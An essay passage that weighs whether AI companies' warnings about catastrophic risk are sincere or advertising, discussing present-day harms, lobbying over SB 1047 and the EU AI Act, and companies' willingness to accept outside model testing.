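Some of AI's harshest critics on the left are also uneasy with calling these warnings advertising. In their Liberal Currents essay, Blix and Glimmer include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they consider inadequate for understanding what the industry is doing.

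The second good argument is that concern about distant dangers draws attention away from present harms. O'Sullivan's examples include algorithms that time warehouse workers' every movement, and people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at violent and abusive material all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He says governments set up expert bodies for hypothetical catastrophes while laws on these matters go out of date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes an academic version of the argument, drawing on Shoshana Zuboff and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal.

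Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that warnings about distant harms distract newspaper readers from present ones, though officials, who have less time to divide between issues, may respond differently. The events of 2026 don't fit the claim neatly either. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, well before Coxon resigned. If he is right that anger over data centres helped Coxon's post to spread, a present harm drew attention to a distant one.

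Branko Marcetic describes a more direct harm in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes those who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. A warning that AI will soon outwit humanity could lead a nurse or an army officer to accept AI's mistakes, even if the warning was meant only to make them careful.

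### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Outsiders can't read an executive's mind, but they can look for behaviour that a salesman would avoid.

| What to look at | What an advertiser would do | What someone giving an honest warning would do |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Ask for rules that are vague, voluntary or harder on rivals | Support binding rules that cost the company money |
| Outside testing | Publicise impressive results and restrict the rest | Let testers in before release and let them publish |
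| Choice of dangers | Mention only those that make the product look strong | Also report faults that would put customers off |
| Private papers | Say something different in private | Say much the same in private |

The companies' responses to proposed laws are the most revealing evidence, and they differ. A month after Altman suggested licences to the Senate, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high-risk" category of the AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and penalised them if they failed. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered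 his own company. The governor vetoed the bill.

Anthropic and an OpenAI executive later funded opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But his praise doesn't restrict OpenAI unless the limits become law, and even then they could benefit whichever company is ahead when they take effect. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals.

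According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic lost government contracts because of its dispute with the Pentagon. That shows it will give up some revenue on principle, although the dispute wasn't about extinction. The delays to new models in 2026 also set the companies back, though perhaps by only a few weeks.

Anthropic's record on testing is mixed. It published the embarrassing details of the AISI exercise, and it gave METR far more access in November than in October. But TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic declined to submit a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing before release. A company that believes its products may be catastrophic has a particularly strong reason to accept such testing.

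In the few private papers that have come out, such as Altman's 2015 email to Musk, the founders expressed the same fears as they did in public. The tobacco companies' files, by contrast, contradicted their public statements.

Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, its shareholders can sell within minutes of a frightening statement. If the company keeps publishing warnings that lower its share price, it will be much harder to call them advertising.
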